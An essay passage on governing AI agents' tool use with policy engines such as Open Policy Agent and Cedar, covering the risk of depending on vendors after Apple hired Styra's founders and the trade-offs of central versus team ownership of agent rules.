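Most companies don't write their own policy engine, so outside developers decide how their rules work. The risk of this dependence became visible in August 2025, when Apple hired the founders of Styra, the company behind Open Policy Agent. According to Cloud Native Now's *Apple Buys Styra Brains, OPA Remains Open*, Apple hired Tim Hinrichs, Torin Sandall and several senior engineers, but didn't buy the company or its assets.

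In an announcement published by Open Policy Agent, the founders promised to continue monthly releases. The maintainers stayed the same, although several now had a different employer. Styra began handing some of its tools to the project, including its commercial version of the engine and Regal, a program that checks Rego for mistakes.

Cloud Native Now credits the foundation that owns the project with cushioning a loss of staff that could otherwise have been fatal. That seems right for the code, which Styra no longer owned and nobody could withdraw. The project has also kept releasing new versions, including the one that corrected `not`. But a foundation can't make Apple give its engineers time for features that Apple doesn't need. The project has 485 contributors by heise online's count, but perhaps only a few of them understand its evaluator. The foundation's ownership also didn't protect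 companies that had bought Styra's management software, because they depended on Styra itself.

Other engines carry similar risks. Nirmata, which thanks its competitor Styra in *Honoring Styra's Contributions To OPA* (2025), is a core maintainer of Kyverno. AWS designed both Cedar and Dogwood. Gatekeeper has a broader base, since Google, Microsoft, Red Hat and Styra built its third version together. Tools made for agents are newer. CNCF (2026) announced in November that OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, had joined the foundation at its lowest maturity level.

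A company can prepare by keeping a copy of the engine's source code and checking who employs its main developers. It should also keep its tests as plain requests with expected decisions. A test specifying that a $600 refund request from an ordinary user should be refused can be used with both Cedar and Rego, so the company could change engines without working out again what its rules were for.

### How much should one team own?

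The case for central ownership of the rules is stronger for agents than for clusters. An application team can understand its own Pods, but a rule that keeps customer records inside the company has to cover every tool an agent could use to send them out, and the owner of one tool can't see the others. A central team can also spend the time to learn Rego or Cedar properly, and auditors can find the rules in one place.

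The case against central ownership is that a central team knows little about the work it regulates. It can't easily tell whether a $700 refund is suspicious or normal for a broken washing machine. Other teams also have to wait for it to review their rule changes. If 40 teams each need two changes a month, it has about four to review every working day. Teams that wait too long ask for broad exceptions or connect their agents directly to tools, and then the central rules don't apply. A mistake in a central rule also spreads everywhere the rule applies, as Cloudflare's outages showed.

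A company could sensibly centralize prohibitions and leave most limits to the people who know the business. The central team would own the gateway, the company-wide `forbid` rules and the maximum allowed for each limit. The support department could then choose its own refund limit below that maximum, and the payment tool's owner would enforce one refund per order. The company can check whether this works by measuring how long teams wait for a rule change and how many agents bypass the gateway to reach tools.
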